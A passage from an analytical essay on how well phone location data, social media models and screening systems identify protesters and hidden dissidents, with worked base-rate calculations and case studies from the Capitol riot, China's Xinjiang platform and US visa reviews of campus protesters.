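| Shop and office workers | 900 | 360 |
| Police | 300 | 120 |
| Journalists | 100 | 40 |
| Counter-protesters | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 7,500 | 2,600 |

If the observer flags every phone in the square, precision is 1,600 out of 2,600, or 62%, so more than a third of the people flagged weren't protesting. Recall is 1,600 out of 5,000 protesters, or 32%. Precision is much lower at a small rally. With only 500 protesters and the same 2,500 other people in the square, the data would contain 160 protesters' phones and 1,000 others, so precision would be about 14%.

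Removing phones that were often in the square in earlier weeks would improve precision. Suppose this removes 90% of the residents and workers, along with the 10% of protesters who live or work nearby. That leaves 1,440 protesters' phones and 388 others, and precision rises to 79%. Most of the 388 belong to police, journalists and counter-protesters, who also came because of the protest.

Counting counter-protesters as supporters is an especially bad mistake when inferring beliefs from location data, because they probably disagree with the crowd. Journalists have a different problem. emptywheel's *Journalists May Be Most at Risk* suggests that they could be the people most exposed by a presumed geofence warrant for the Capitol, an order for a company to disclose which devices were in an area at a given time.

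Protesters who fear punishment have the most reason to leave their phones at home, so they are probably over-represented among the fifth of the crowd whose phones are missing from the data. They are also the people a repressive government would most want to find.

### Whose phone was it?

In early 2021 New York Times journalists showed that a phone's location record can be used to identify its owner. CBS News reports in *Leaked smartphone app data led New York Times reporters straight to Capitol rioters* that an anonymous source had given them phone location data from the day of the Capitol attack. The data contained no names or phone numbers, but the journalists connected dozens of devices to their owners and found names, home addresses, phone numbers and social media accounts, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *NYT Easily Tracks Location Data From Capitol Riots* (2021). In one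 case they tracked three members of the same family.

This is strong evidence that advertising data can identify people, and it fits the finding that four points were enough to single out 95% of people in a phone dataset. It is much weaker evidence of how often identification succeeds. The data covered thousands of phones, according to Raw Story's *Capitol rioters busted within seconds because they carried their cellphones to insurrection*, and the journalists named the owners of dozens. They may have stopped once they had made their point, or they may have found the rest much harder to identify. Readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many owners the journalists tried to identify.

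How much location records reveal depends on their precision. SafeGraph defined a phone's home as its most common night-time location over six weeks, to the nearest 153-metre square, which might contain one farmhouse or several hundred flats. Zhang and colleagues used even coarser data, because SafeGraph had grouped the phones by census block group and added random noise to the counts. The Times journalists had positions for individual devices, so they could do what academic users of the grouped data couldn't.

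Police often don't need to work out who owns a phone, because phone companies know who pays for each number. But the payer may be a parent or employer rather than the person carrying the phone. Location records were used more safely in the defendant's case that Reason describes, where investigators already had a suspect and used the phone data to support other evidence. Searching for suspects among the phones inside a boundary is prone to all the errors in the table.

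### What does the owner believe?

The profile Mobilewalla published of people at the George Floyd protests of 2020 illustrates how little an observer may learn about belief even from a large amount of data. Datta said he and a few employees chose places where they expected protests, including the Floyd memorial site in Minneapolis and Gracie Mansion in New York. They analysed the 16,902 devices there between 29 and 31 May, nearly half of them in New York and the rest in Los Angeles, Minneapolis and Atlanta. The company's software guessed each owner's race, age and sex from location data, browser histories and other records.

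Mobilewalla's *New Report Reveals Demographics of Black Lives Matter Protesters* (2020) reported that most protesters were white and that most lived in the city where they protested. The white share ranged from 76% in Atlanta and New York to 85% in Minneapolis. It gives no error rates, and BuzzFeed News said it was unclear how accurate the analysis was.

Some results suggest the errors could be large. The company put 66% to 69% of protesters in the 18 to 34 age group, less than 10% in the 35 to 54 group and 20% to 24% in the group aged 55 and over. A crowd with at least twice as many people in the oldest group as in the middle one would be very unusual. The company also put Hispanic participation below 10% in all four cities, although nearly half the residents of Los Angeles are Hispanic. BuzzFeed News lists one of the report's racial categories as "Caucasian/Others", so some of those described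 as white may have been people the software couldn't place in another group.

The finding that protesters were mostly local has some outside support. Kornfield, Ramsey and colleagues reviewed data on more than 2,600 people detained by police in 15 cities after Floyd's death, and found that they were young and diverse and had demonstrated close to home. But police don't arrest protesters at random, so this is only a partial check. Mobilewalla's sample was also small compared with the whole movement. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Contours of the George Floyd Uprising* (2021) conservatively counts 2.7 million participants in anti-racism events after 25 May 2020.

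Mobilewalla's categories did not include political views. Guessing a person's party from the estimated race, age and sex would probably be less accurate than guessing it from true demographics, which Kim and Zilinsky did with roughly 64% accuracy.

Attending a protest is a better clue to political loyalty than age or sex, though what it suggests depends on the event. The 6 January crowd gathered to support a sitting president, so being there suggested loyalty to him. The marchers of 2020 were protesting against police violence, so their presence is weaker evidence of which party or leader they supported.

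Sonin and colleagues found that more people went to Washington on 6 January from communities that had voted more heavily for Donald Trump, were nearer to a chapter of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, or used the social network Parler more. These measures describe places, so knowing that 70% of a community voted for Trump would not show whether a phone from there belonged to a supporter, a reporter or someone visiting a relative.

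### Can everyday visits reveal a party?

A person's ordinary movements might also reveal their politics. In *Experienced partisan segregation across patterns of mobility behavior in US cities*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) analysed six months of mobility data from 1.2 million people in 11 metropolitan areas. They gave each person a score equal to the Republican share minus the Democratic share of the 2016 presidential vote in their home precinct. They then gave each shop, park or library the average score of its visitors, weighted by the time they spent there. A café would score −0.2 if half of its customer time came from people scoring −0.6 and half from people scoring +0.2.

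The scores of places had a correlation of 0.81 with the vote in the surrounding precinct. Relative to the typical score in their city, parks averaged −0.12, libraries −0.07, golf courses +0.06 and farms +0.08. These differences are small. A score of −0.12 means that the average visitor came from a precinct where the Democratic share was about 6 percentage points higher than for a typical place in that city, assuming the same third-party share.

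The study had no data on each person's own party, so it can't show whether golfers are more Republican than neighbours who don't play golf. A model trained on these scores could at best learn to predict how a person's neighbourhood votes. Someone with that person's address could look that up, so a location model would add information only if it predicted party better than the home precinct's vote does.

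Tonin and colleagues also calculated the political mix of the people each person encountered while travelling. Differences between counties and census tracts accounted for most of the variation in this mix, from 74% in Miami to 91% in Washington. People who travelled further tended to encounter a more mixed group, which would make their politics harder to infer from where they went.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using party registration. Churches and schools drew more one-sided groups of visitors than stadiums, malls and museums, partly because churches and schools mostly serve people who live nearby. This study also assigned visitors' politics by home area. Only 30 states and Washington DC record party registration, so the researchers used estimates for the other 20. *Political polarization on the move* found no significant link between a county's politics and whether its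 residents travelled to politically similar counties.

To learn whether people's movements reveal anything about their politics that their addresses don't, researchers need to know each person's political views. In *Lifestyle polarization on a college campus*, Talaifar, Jordan and colleagues asked up to 1,229 students about their politics, collected data from their phones, including location, and compared liberals and conservatives on 61 everyday behaviours. All the students attended the same university, so differences between neighbourhoods mattered much less than in the city studies.

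*Liberals and conservatives live differently* (Dolan, 2025) reports that conservatives were more likely to spend time in religious spaces and at fraternities or sororities, while liberals spent more time in transit and visited more varied places. The differences were small, about the size of those between men and women in the same sample, but most remained after the researchers controlled for traits such as personality and religiosity, so movement seems to carry some political information of its own. The researchers didn't test how often a model could correctly guess a student's politics from it, and some of their 61 behaviours came from microphones and short surveys, which a location broker wouldn't have.

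The religious finding also suggests that the city study may have missed some of the most useful clues, because its data provider's rules excluded places of worship. Including them might reveal more, although many members of a congregation live near one another and so share the politics of their area.

The same project asked 156 other students which behaviours were more common among liberals or conservatives. They were wrong about three in every four behaviours, mostly because they imagined differences that didn't exist. An investigator who judged a stranger's politics from a list of places visited, with no data on how real partisans behave, would probably make the same mistake.

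## Forecasting who will protest or dissent

Location records can at best show who was at a protest after it has happened. A government that wants to act sooner needs to forecast whether a protest will happen, how large it will be or whether a particular person will join. A forecaster can predict protests accurately and still know almost nothing about which individuals will take part. If the forecaster knows for certain that 1,000 of a city's 100,000 adults will march on Saturday, an adult picked at random still has only a 1% chance of marching.

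### Whether a protest will happen

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded an unusually well-tested event forecaster called EMBERS. From November 2012, it forecast unrest in ten Latin American countries. Five models processed news, blogs, tweets and other public data, and the system merged their output into alerts (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*). Each alert gave the date and city of an expected protest, the group that would take part, their grievance and a probability.

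The system emailed its alerts to IARPA as it produced them, so the developers couldn't adjust them afterwards. MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, scored the alerts against a catalogue of protests that its analysts had compiled from newspapers. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) compares the results with IARPA's targets, which appear in brackets.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
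|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Average lead time in days | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |
| Quality of matches, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |

By month 36, 87% of alerts matched a reported protest (precision), and alerts had anticipated 79% of reported protests (recall), with an average lead time of almost ten days. In early 2014 the first paper had reported a precision of 69%, a recall of 82% and a lead time of 8.9 days.

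The rules for a match were generous. Under the basic version, an alert could count if a protest took place in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. A forecast of a student march in Rio on the 1st could match a truckers' strike in São Paulo on the 7th, although it would earn only about 0.8 of the 4 points for quality. The average quality score was 3.4, so most matches were much closer. Lead time was also measured to the date of the newspaper report rather than the protest, so an alert sent on the day of a march could still count as early.

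A fairer test compares EMBERS with a simple rule that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the past three months. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS scored about 0.4 quality points higher under the loose matching rules and 1.0 higher when a match also had to be within 300 kilometres. The advantage showed mainly in months of upheaval, and the simple rule did about as well in calm months.

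Much of the system's skill came from detecting announcements of protests. Organisers of a large protest have to publicise the time and place, and one of the models searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. That model produced about 68% of the alerts during Brazil's mass protests of June 2013. But EMBERS missed the start of those protests, which were set off by a rise in bus fares, and caught up only as they grew. In December 2014 it underestimated a day of protests across Mexico, possibly because people wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which the software couldn't recognise as a date.

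Muthiah and colleagues think spontaneous protests are hard to forecast because, even if a model detects widespread anger, it still has to predict which incident will bring people into the streets.

More recent work has concentrated on forecasting protests a day ahead. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports that two machine learning models forecast the next day's protest activity well during the 2024 uprising that brought down the government. The strongest predictor was recent violence against protesters by the authorities or other organised groups. These models forecast the course of an uprising that had already begun, which is easier than foreseeing its start. *Online social networks and offline protest* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Mocanu and colleagues, 2015) analysed almost 14 million tweets from 16 countries during the Arab Spring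 and found that when more people converged on the same hashtags, more protests followed the next day.

### How large it will be

EMBERS forecast the number of separate protests, not how many people would attend each one, and its errors were often about scale. It predicted the start of Brazil's protests in March 2015 but not the sudden rise in their number, and it overestimated a truckers' protest in Colombia that February.

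The amount of online discussion may be a poor predictor of a protest's size. *Predictive Analysis for Social Diffusion* (2009) examined blog posts about events that might have led to large protests. The volume of posts didn't separate the events that did from those that didn't significantly better than chance. Early spread across blog communities that otherwise had little to do with each other did separate them. A thousand posts from one circle of activists may reach only people who would have come anyway, while the same number spread across many circles can reach new recruits. The test used past events, and a significant result shows only that the method beats guessing, not that it is usually right.

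### Whether a particular person will join

Sociologists have long suspected that people go to protests because their friends do. Larson, Nagler and colleagues (2019), in *Social Networks and Protest Participation*, tested this on the march in Paris in January 2015, after gunmen killed 12 people at the satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo. From people who had used popular hashtags about the attack during the protest, they took 764 whose tweets carried coordinates at the site and compared them with 764 who were elsewhere in Paris. They then collected the accounts each person followed and the accounts those accounts followed, almost 130 million in all.

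About 40% of the marchers had no ties to anyone else in their group, compared with more than 80% of the non-marchers, according to *You're More Likely to Protest if Your Friends Are Protesting, Too* (2020), a summary from CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study. The comparison is a good one because both groups were in Paris and cared enough to tweet about the attack.

The study describes marchers, though, and doesn't predict who will march. Its figures don't show that a rule such as "anyone with ties to marchers will march" would be right about 70% of the time. The rule's accuracy would depend on how many non-marchers had ties to marchers, whereas the 80% figure concerns ties among the non-marchers. A forecaster also wouldn't know yet who the marchers were. The ties don't prove influence either, since friends may turn up together because they already agree. The French president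 joined this march, so its participants had little reason to hide.

Mejova, An and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Political Activism around Gun Debate via Social Media*, came much closer to real prediction. They studied people who tweeted about guns before the March for Our Lives, a US protest for stricter gun laws on 24 March 2018. Paid workers read tweets from the day of the march to identify people who said they were there. The final sample had 631 of these people and 575 others, chosen at random from the remaining users in proportion to each state's share. The model used only their tweets from before the march and facts about their accounts and home counties.

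The best version was right 81% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.82. Used alone, what people wrote gave 79% accuracy, the make-up of their home county 60%, and their position in the retweet network 57%. Future marchers had tweeted more about guns and used "I", "we" and words about time more often. Some of them may have been mentioning their plans.

The comparison group made the task easier than it sounds. Nearly all the marchers supported gun control, but the researchers classified about a fifth of the wider pool as gun rights supporters. The model could rule out many of those people by recognising which side they were on. To find out whether it can predict action as well as opinion, researchers would need to compare marchers with gun control supporters who stayed at home. Some of the 575 people in the comparison group may also have marched without tweeting about it. The two groups were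 almost the same size, but only 658 of the 1.86 million users who passed the researchers' filters had declared that they attended. A model run on all 1.86 million would therefore be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

*Predicting Online Protest Participation of Social Media Users* (Ranganath, Morstatter and colleagues, 2016) takes on an easier task, predicting whether a user's next post will declare support for a protest. It uses Twitter data on protests around the Nigerian elections, and its model combines the user's earlier posts with messages other people sent to them. This is a true forecast because the model uses only information from before the post. The abstract describes the results as effective but gives no score. People who post in support of a protest may not attend it.

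The people who post online differ from the people who march. Christopher Barrie and Arun Frey tried to infer the make-up of the 2017 Women's March from Twitter alone and found persistent differences between protesters sampled online and those sampled on the ground, according to the University of Oxford's *Challenges and opportunities using Twitter data*. Online gestures also involve little effort or risk. *Psycho-Demographic Analysis of the Facebook Rainbow Campaign* (2016) used about 800,000 profiles to predict who would put a rainbow filter on their picture in support of marriage equality. Likes were the best predictor, and people were more likely to take part if many of their friends had. The filter was a public statement of opinion, so predicting who will use it is closer to predicting someone's views than to predicting whether they will take a risk.

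Surveys can reach people who never post online. *Let the poor breathe* (2025), a working paper from the African polling network Afrobarometer, used surveys of Nigerians from 2017, 2020 and 2022 to examine whether poverty makes people more likely to join anti-government protests. It measured individual and community poverty and also looked at ethnicity. Models like this estimate how much one circumstance changes the average rate of protest. This can help a great deal in explaining unrest but very little in identifying individual protesters. For example, if poverty raised the share of people who protest from 5% to 10% (invented figures), 90% of poor people would still not protest.

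Mejova and colleagues cite a 2015 review of surveys on social media and political participation, in which more than 80% of the estimated relationships between the two were positive. Those surveys mostly asked people what they had already done, and relied on respondents being willing to tell an interviewer that they had protested.

Governments don't always need a model to guess who will protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a 2022 case in Henan, China, where customers of troubled rural banks wanted to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. A list of depositors would have been enough to identify the people with a grievance.

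### Opponents who stay silent

The people in these studies were labelled as participants because they had announced their participation or admitted it to an interviewer. Someone who opposes the government silently provides no such label. The economist Timur Kuran calls this behaviour preference falsification, which means responding to social or political pressure by publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view.

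Kuran's idea explains why a country can look calm until shortly before a revolt. Suppose eight of the ten adults in a village privately oppose the ruler, and each will speak out once a certain number of others have done so. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the first person speaks out alone, which prompts the second, and those two prompt the third. This continues until all eight are protesting.

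If the second person waited for two others to speak out instead of one, the first person would still speak out, but nobody would follow. Private opinion in the village would be the same as before, but an observer would see one dissident and nine apparently loyal citizens. A model trained on this village would learn from nine "loyal" labels, seven of them wrong. It would also have no way to tell that one slightly braver person would have been enough to set off an uprising. Whether someone protests depends partly on what others do, so even perfect knowledge of a person's opinions wouldn't be enough to predict it.

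The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that this problem gets worse as repression increases. Censors delete critical posts and frightened people stop writing them, so the AI meant to detect criticism has fewer examples to learn from and works less well. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of Yang's paper, which calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

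Yang used Chinese censorship data to test how past repression affects AI's accuracy. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the study scored the sensitivity of 10 million posts on the social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had used. AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. Accuracy dropped further during crises, when people say things they had previously kept to themselves, in language that was rare in the model's training data. Adding more censored data barely helped, but adding uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of Yang's work, reports the same findings and calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

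This is direct evidence about recognising forbidden posts, not about identifying people who hide their views. The shortage should make the second task even harder, because silent opponents write no posts. China's 2022 protests against Covid restrictions showed another limit, as demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper that left censors no words to recognise. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, the movement had grown over months despite heavy online censorship and surveillance.

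Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local authorities may also distort the data, suppressing alerts when their superiors want stability and inflating them when they want vigilance. A model trained on those records would partly learn what officials thought their superiors wanted to hear.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that authoritarian governments short of examples of dissent might turn to posts from X or Facebook. Farrell cautions that uncensored conversation abroad differs from what people in China would say if they could speak freely. Large language models may also ease the shortage, since they learn from text written in many countries, but they can't find critics who write nothing.

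### Can behaviour reveal what people hide?

The main objection to Yang's argument is that people can control what they say more easily than what they do. Someone may praise the leader online while reading banned news through software that hides their location. EMBERS used similar evidence at the country level by counting requests to Tor, a network that hides its users' identities and locations. Chinese companies also appear to collect more than forbidden words. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested a commercial censorship system and found that it often disagreed with human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

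None of this shows that behaviour identifies hidden opponents accurately. Cao and colleagues tested how the system reviewed content, not whether its profiles matched people's private opinions. In the closest available test, the German browsing studies, months of records predicted votes no better than a few background facts did. Behaviour may be harder to fake than speech, but most of it also has less to do with politics. A careful person can stop the most revealing behaviours, such as using Tor, once people know the government is watching for them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people leaving phones at home and changing their routes for this reason.

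A crisis could also give a government the labels it lacks. People who speak out identify themselves, and the government could then train a model on their earlier behavior. But these would be the people with the lowest thresholds for speaking out, or those whose friends had already joined in, and they may not resemble those who stayed silent.

Governments can also suppress opposition without knowing what people think. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology helped to suppress dissent. Cameras that make protesters easy to identify raise people's threshold for protesting. This deters hidden opponents without identifying them, which makes public behaviour an even worse guide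 to private opinion.

List experiments can estimate how many people hold a hidden view, but they don't identify those people. A regime could use them to check a model. If the model flagged 5% of a district as opponents and a list experiment put opposition at 25%, the regime would have reason to think the model was missing most opponents. The size of the gap would be uncertain, though, given the undercounting in the Russian list experiments.

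## Screening a whole population for disloyalty

The study of marchers in the US gun debate showed that a model can do well in a balanced test and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags among millions of people. A government that screens its whole population for hidden opponents faces the same problem, because open dissidents are rare and there is no labeled data on silent ones.

### The base-rate calculation

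Suppose a government screens one million people, of whom 1%, or 10,000, are dissidents. Its model catches 85% of the dissidents and correctly clears 85% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the 85% accuracy is generous, since the Facebook Likes model achieved the equivalent of about 77% on the easier task of predicting party.

The model flags 8,500 of the 10,000 dissidents and 15% of the 990,000 other people, or 148,500. Only 5.4% of the 157,000 flagged people are dissidents. Because other people outnumber dissidents by 99 to 1, even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

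The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Recall here is 0.85, and the false alarm rate, the share of other people whom the model wrongly flags, is 0.15. The table shows how the model would perform among one million people at different base rates.

| Share who are dissidents | People flagged | Dissidents among them | Precision |
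|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150,700 | 850 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 157,000 | 8,500 | 5.4% |
| 30% | 360,000 | 255,000 | 71% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 425,000 | 85% |

Precision, the share of flagged people who are dissidents, matches the 85% from a balanced test only when half the population are dissidents. If 1% are dissidents, a model that still caught 85% of them would have to clear more than 99.1% of everyone else for half of its flags to be right. If it cleared 95% of everyone else, about 15% of its flags would be right.

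The German browsing study is a real example of the problem, with a much higher base rate of about 13%. A flag from its model only doubled the chance that someone was an AfD voter.

A government could test the flagged people again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, precision would rise from 5.4% to about 24%. A third such test would raise it to 65%, although the three tests together would catch only 61% of the dissidents. But a second model that uses the same phone and purchase records would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. The improvement depends on new evidence, such as the findings of an investigator who doesn't assume the first result was right.

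### Why a state might screen anyway

At a precision of 5.4%, dissidents are still 5.4 times as common in the flagged group as in the population. A security service that investigated 157,000 people at random would find about 1,570 dissidents, while one that investigated the 157,000 people flagged by the model would find 8,500. A police force willing to question 148,500 innocent people could use such a list, but a court that has to be sure about each person couldn't.

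The service could also start with the people who have the highest scores instead of investigating everyone on the list. The model is likely to be right about them more often, as GPT-4o was in its most confident guesses about Reddit users. But high scores tend to go to people who have said something revealing, and a service can often find those people with an ordinary search.

The model can also be useful for clearing people. Of the 843,000 people it clears, 1,500 are dissidents, or about 0.18%, compared with 1% of the whole population. An agency choosing whom to hire or promote might accept that rate. It would turn away many loyal applicants, but they would bear most of the harm.

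Precision also depends on whom the state counts as disloyal. The list experiments in China estimated support for the Communist Party at between 50% and 70%. If officials treated everyone else as disloyal, the base rate would be 30% to 50%, and most flags would be correct. But the model would flag more than a third of the population, far more people than a state could easily investigate.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

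The best-documented attempt to screen a population is in Xinjiang, a region of western China that is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The authorities describe their campaign there as a fight against terrorism, but Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) says it reaches anyone suspected of political disloyalty, which could mean any Uyghur. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a study of the software that police used in the campaign, credible estimates suggest that up to one million people were in "political education" camps.

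The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines records about residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, obtained the mobile app officials use to access the platform and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and didn't connect to the platform's servers, so they could see what the app prompted officials to record and investigate, but not how the central system selected people for investigation.

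Many of the things the app treated as suspicious were lawful and ordinary:

- using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks, which hide what a person does online
- using an unusual amount of electricity
- using a phone registered to someone else, or one that had dropped off the network
- staying abroad "too long", or being related to someone who had just got a new phone number
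- donating to a mosque, or preaching the Quran without authorisation
- rarely socialising with neighbours, or often avoiding the front door

An alert about electricity use, for example, showed an official the meter readings and a menu of explanations, such as new appliances, building work or farming. The menu also included "No explanation", which counted as suspicious. The official then decided whether the police should investigate further.

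Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver isn't the car's registered owner, investigate". It was unclear whether the central system also used more advanced methods. These rules don't need labelled examples, so a shortage of known dissidents doesn't hamper them as it would a trained model. But their accuracy depends on whether officials are right about how disloyal people behave, and people can be as bad at this kind of guess as the American students were about liberals and conservatives.

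Points systems can penalize traits that are too common to be useful for screening. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang 2025), reports that Xinjiang administrators often rated people on a 100-point scale, deducting points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or simply being Uyghur. A trait is informative only if it is more common among the people the state is looking for than among everyone else. Where most residents are Uyghur, deducting points for being Uyghur lowers most residents' scores and does little to separate one from another.

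#### One week in June 2017

According to the Xinjiang Party Committee's leaked *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the platform notified local governments in four southern prefectures of 24,412 people it classed as suspicious between 19 and 25 June 2017.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
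| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |

In the English translation, the numbers of people flagged in each prefecture add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the four outcomes leave 419 people unaccounted for. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, and Kang also reports that most of the people flagged that week were detained.

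The 64% measures how often officials acted on a flag, not the platform's precision, which is the share of flags that were right. None of the four outcomes is "cleared", although under the bulletin a public official with no problems can give a written guarantee and resolve the matter with their employer.

The bulletin also lists problems that officials met when they checked the names. Some people had moved away, some were using phones and identity documents that weren't theirs, and some had died but their documents were still being used by others. The Xinjiang Party Committee treated people who were hard to check as more suspicious, calling them "risks within risks", although such problems would ordinarily be reasons to distrust the list.

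#### Who ended up in detention

A second leak includes reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet from about late 2018 that lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures. The group is confident that the list is genuine. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and a phone number on the list led to a detainee's sister.

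A woman whom the group calls Ms. T was detained because her sister had called her four times from a foreign number in March 2017, which led the platform to flag her for "links to sensitive countries". Others on the list had studied the Quran without permission, travelled outside Aksu, repeatedly switched off their phones or been "born after the 1980s", a generation considered untrustworthy.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about 10% of cases, and didn't accuse any of those people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were listed because of a relative or other connection. The list covers only detainees, so it doesn't show how many flagged people officials didn't detain.

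What is known about the officials' investigations suggests that they didn't work as the independent second test described above. An official told Human Rights Watch that local areas had arrest quotas, so officers began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. Later, tired officials asked flagged villagers leading questions, such as whether they had simply been working in the fields, and recorded that all was well. The first practice adds false alarms and the second hides real cases, so a supervisor can't learn from either whether the platform was right.

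Engineers also found errors in the software. According to Kang, staff at Landasoft, which made it, rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk could go free. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, said officers were told that "computers cannot lie". He also said the authorities thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to let one criminal escape. With that attitude to false alarms, they had little reason to care that precision was low.

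The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to prevent terrorism and crime, respects citizens' privacy and legal rights, and doesn't target any ethnic group. The leaked lists seem inconsistent with this, particularly the claim about legal rights, since people were sent to the camps for behaviour that Chinese law doesn't forbid.

Human Rights Watch cites government reports that officials also use the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model members of the Communist Party. A state that vets people this way relies on the platform to clear people as well as to flag them.

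### Party members and petitioners

A Chinese research institute has tried to measure loyalty more directly. In July 2022 Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* described a video from the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center in which a man sat at a screen, took a test and received a score. The device used facial expressions, brain waves and the skin's electrical conductivity together to judge how well party members had absorbed political education. The institute said this would help measure how grateful they felt to the party and how far they followed its lead. It soon deleted the post.

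Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge 'Loyalty' of Party Members*, citing The Times, reports that the trial monitored only 43 party members, all on the institute's own research team. The reports give no accuracy figure and no sign that the party later used the device. Even if the sensors worked perfectly, they would measure attention or emotion during a lesson, which are poor measures of loyalty because a loyal member may be bored by a lecture and an opponent may follow it closely out of anger or fear.

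Outside Xinjiang, much of the surveillance Kang describes targets people the police already know. The Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province, have spent 16 years protesting against the seizure of their land. The government receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls. In the past few years they have tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times, but men have intercepted them, often before they set off. Predicting these trips from ticket purchases requires no model of political belief. The base rate is also hardly a problem, because the police are watching a short list of people who have openly complained.

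Language models could make wider searches cheaper. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that the Chinese authorities are using them to automate censorship, expand surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Wider use doesn't show that the guesses are accurate, and the shortage of honest examples that Yang identified affects these systems too.

### Foreign students and campus protesters in the United States

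Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (March 2025) reported a plan called "Catch and Revoke". Senior State Department officials said the department would cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders.

A review of this size would also have a base-rate problem. Suppose that 200 of 50,000 students had posted support for a terrorist group, and that a model caught 95% of them and cleared 95% of the others. It would flag 190 students correctly and 2,490 wrongly, so 93% of the flags would be false alarms. People could then read the flagged posts, which would be a good second test if they agreed on what counted as support.

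Court records give a detailed account of how officials reviewed campus protesters, which differs from the Axios report. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) sued over what it called a policy of deporting people for their views. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025), which held a nine-day trial, Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, told its intelligence office in early March 2025 to "look at the protesters". Peter Hatch, who had run the office since 2019, had never received such a request.

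Hatch's analysts worked through about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists people it accuses of hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. Others came from another outside group, Betar US, and from senior officials. To get through the names quickly, the agency moved in analysts from counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, or fewer than 250 people. Another division compiled the information and referred cases to the State Department, which decided what to do.

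The analysts reviewed the names of more than 5,000 people, most of whom never became the subject of a report. Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers*, a summary of the case that draws on the plaintiffs' brief, says that the team flagged more than 5,000 people for visa revocation or deportation, but the court's findings don't support that.

The court's account of this review describes analysts and mentions no AI. Nobody had defined the target, a problem that software wouldn't solve. Hatch received no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". John Armstrong, the senior State Department official who wrote recommendations for Secretary of State Marco Rubio, received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026). Without an agreed definition, nobody can say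 which flags were false alarms.

Some referrals also treated presence at a protest as evidence of belief. One concerned Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident who faced charges including trespass and disorderly conduct after a demonstration at Barnard College. The referral letter said protesters had handed out flyers written by Hamas, and that Chung's involvement matched the administration's focus on deporting "Hamas sympathizers". The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts noted that there was no allegation or evidence that Chung had handed out any. This is the same weak inference as judging people's beliefs from their phone's location in a crowd, though here investigators also cited social media posts.

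#### The government's account and the critics'

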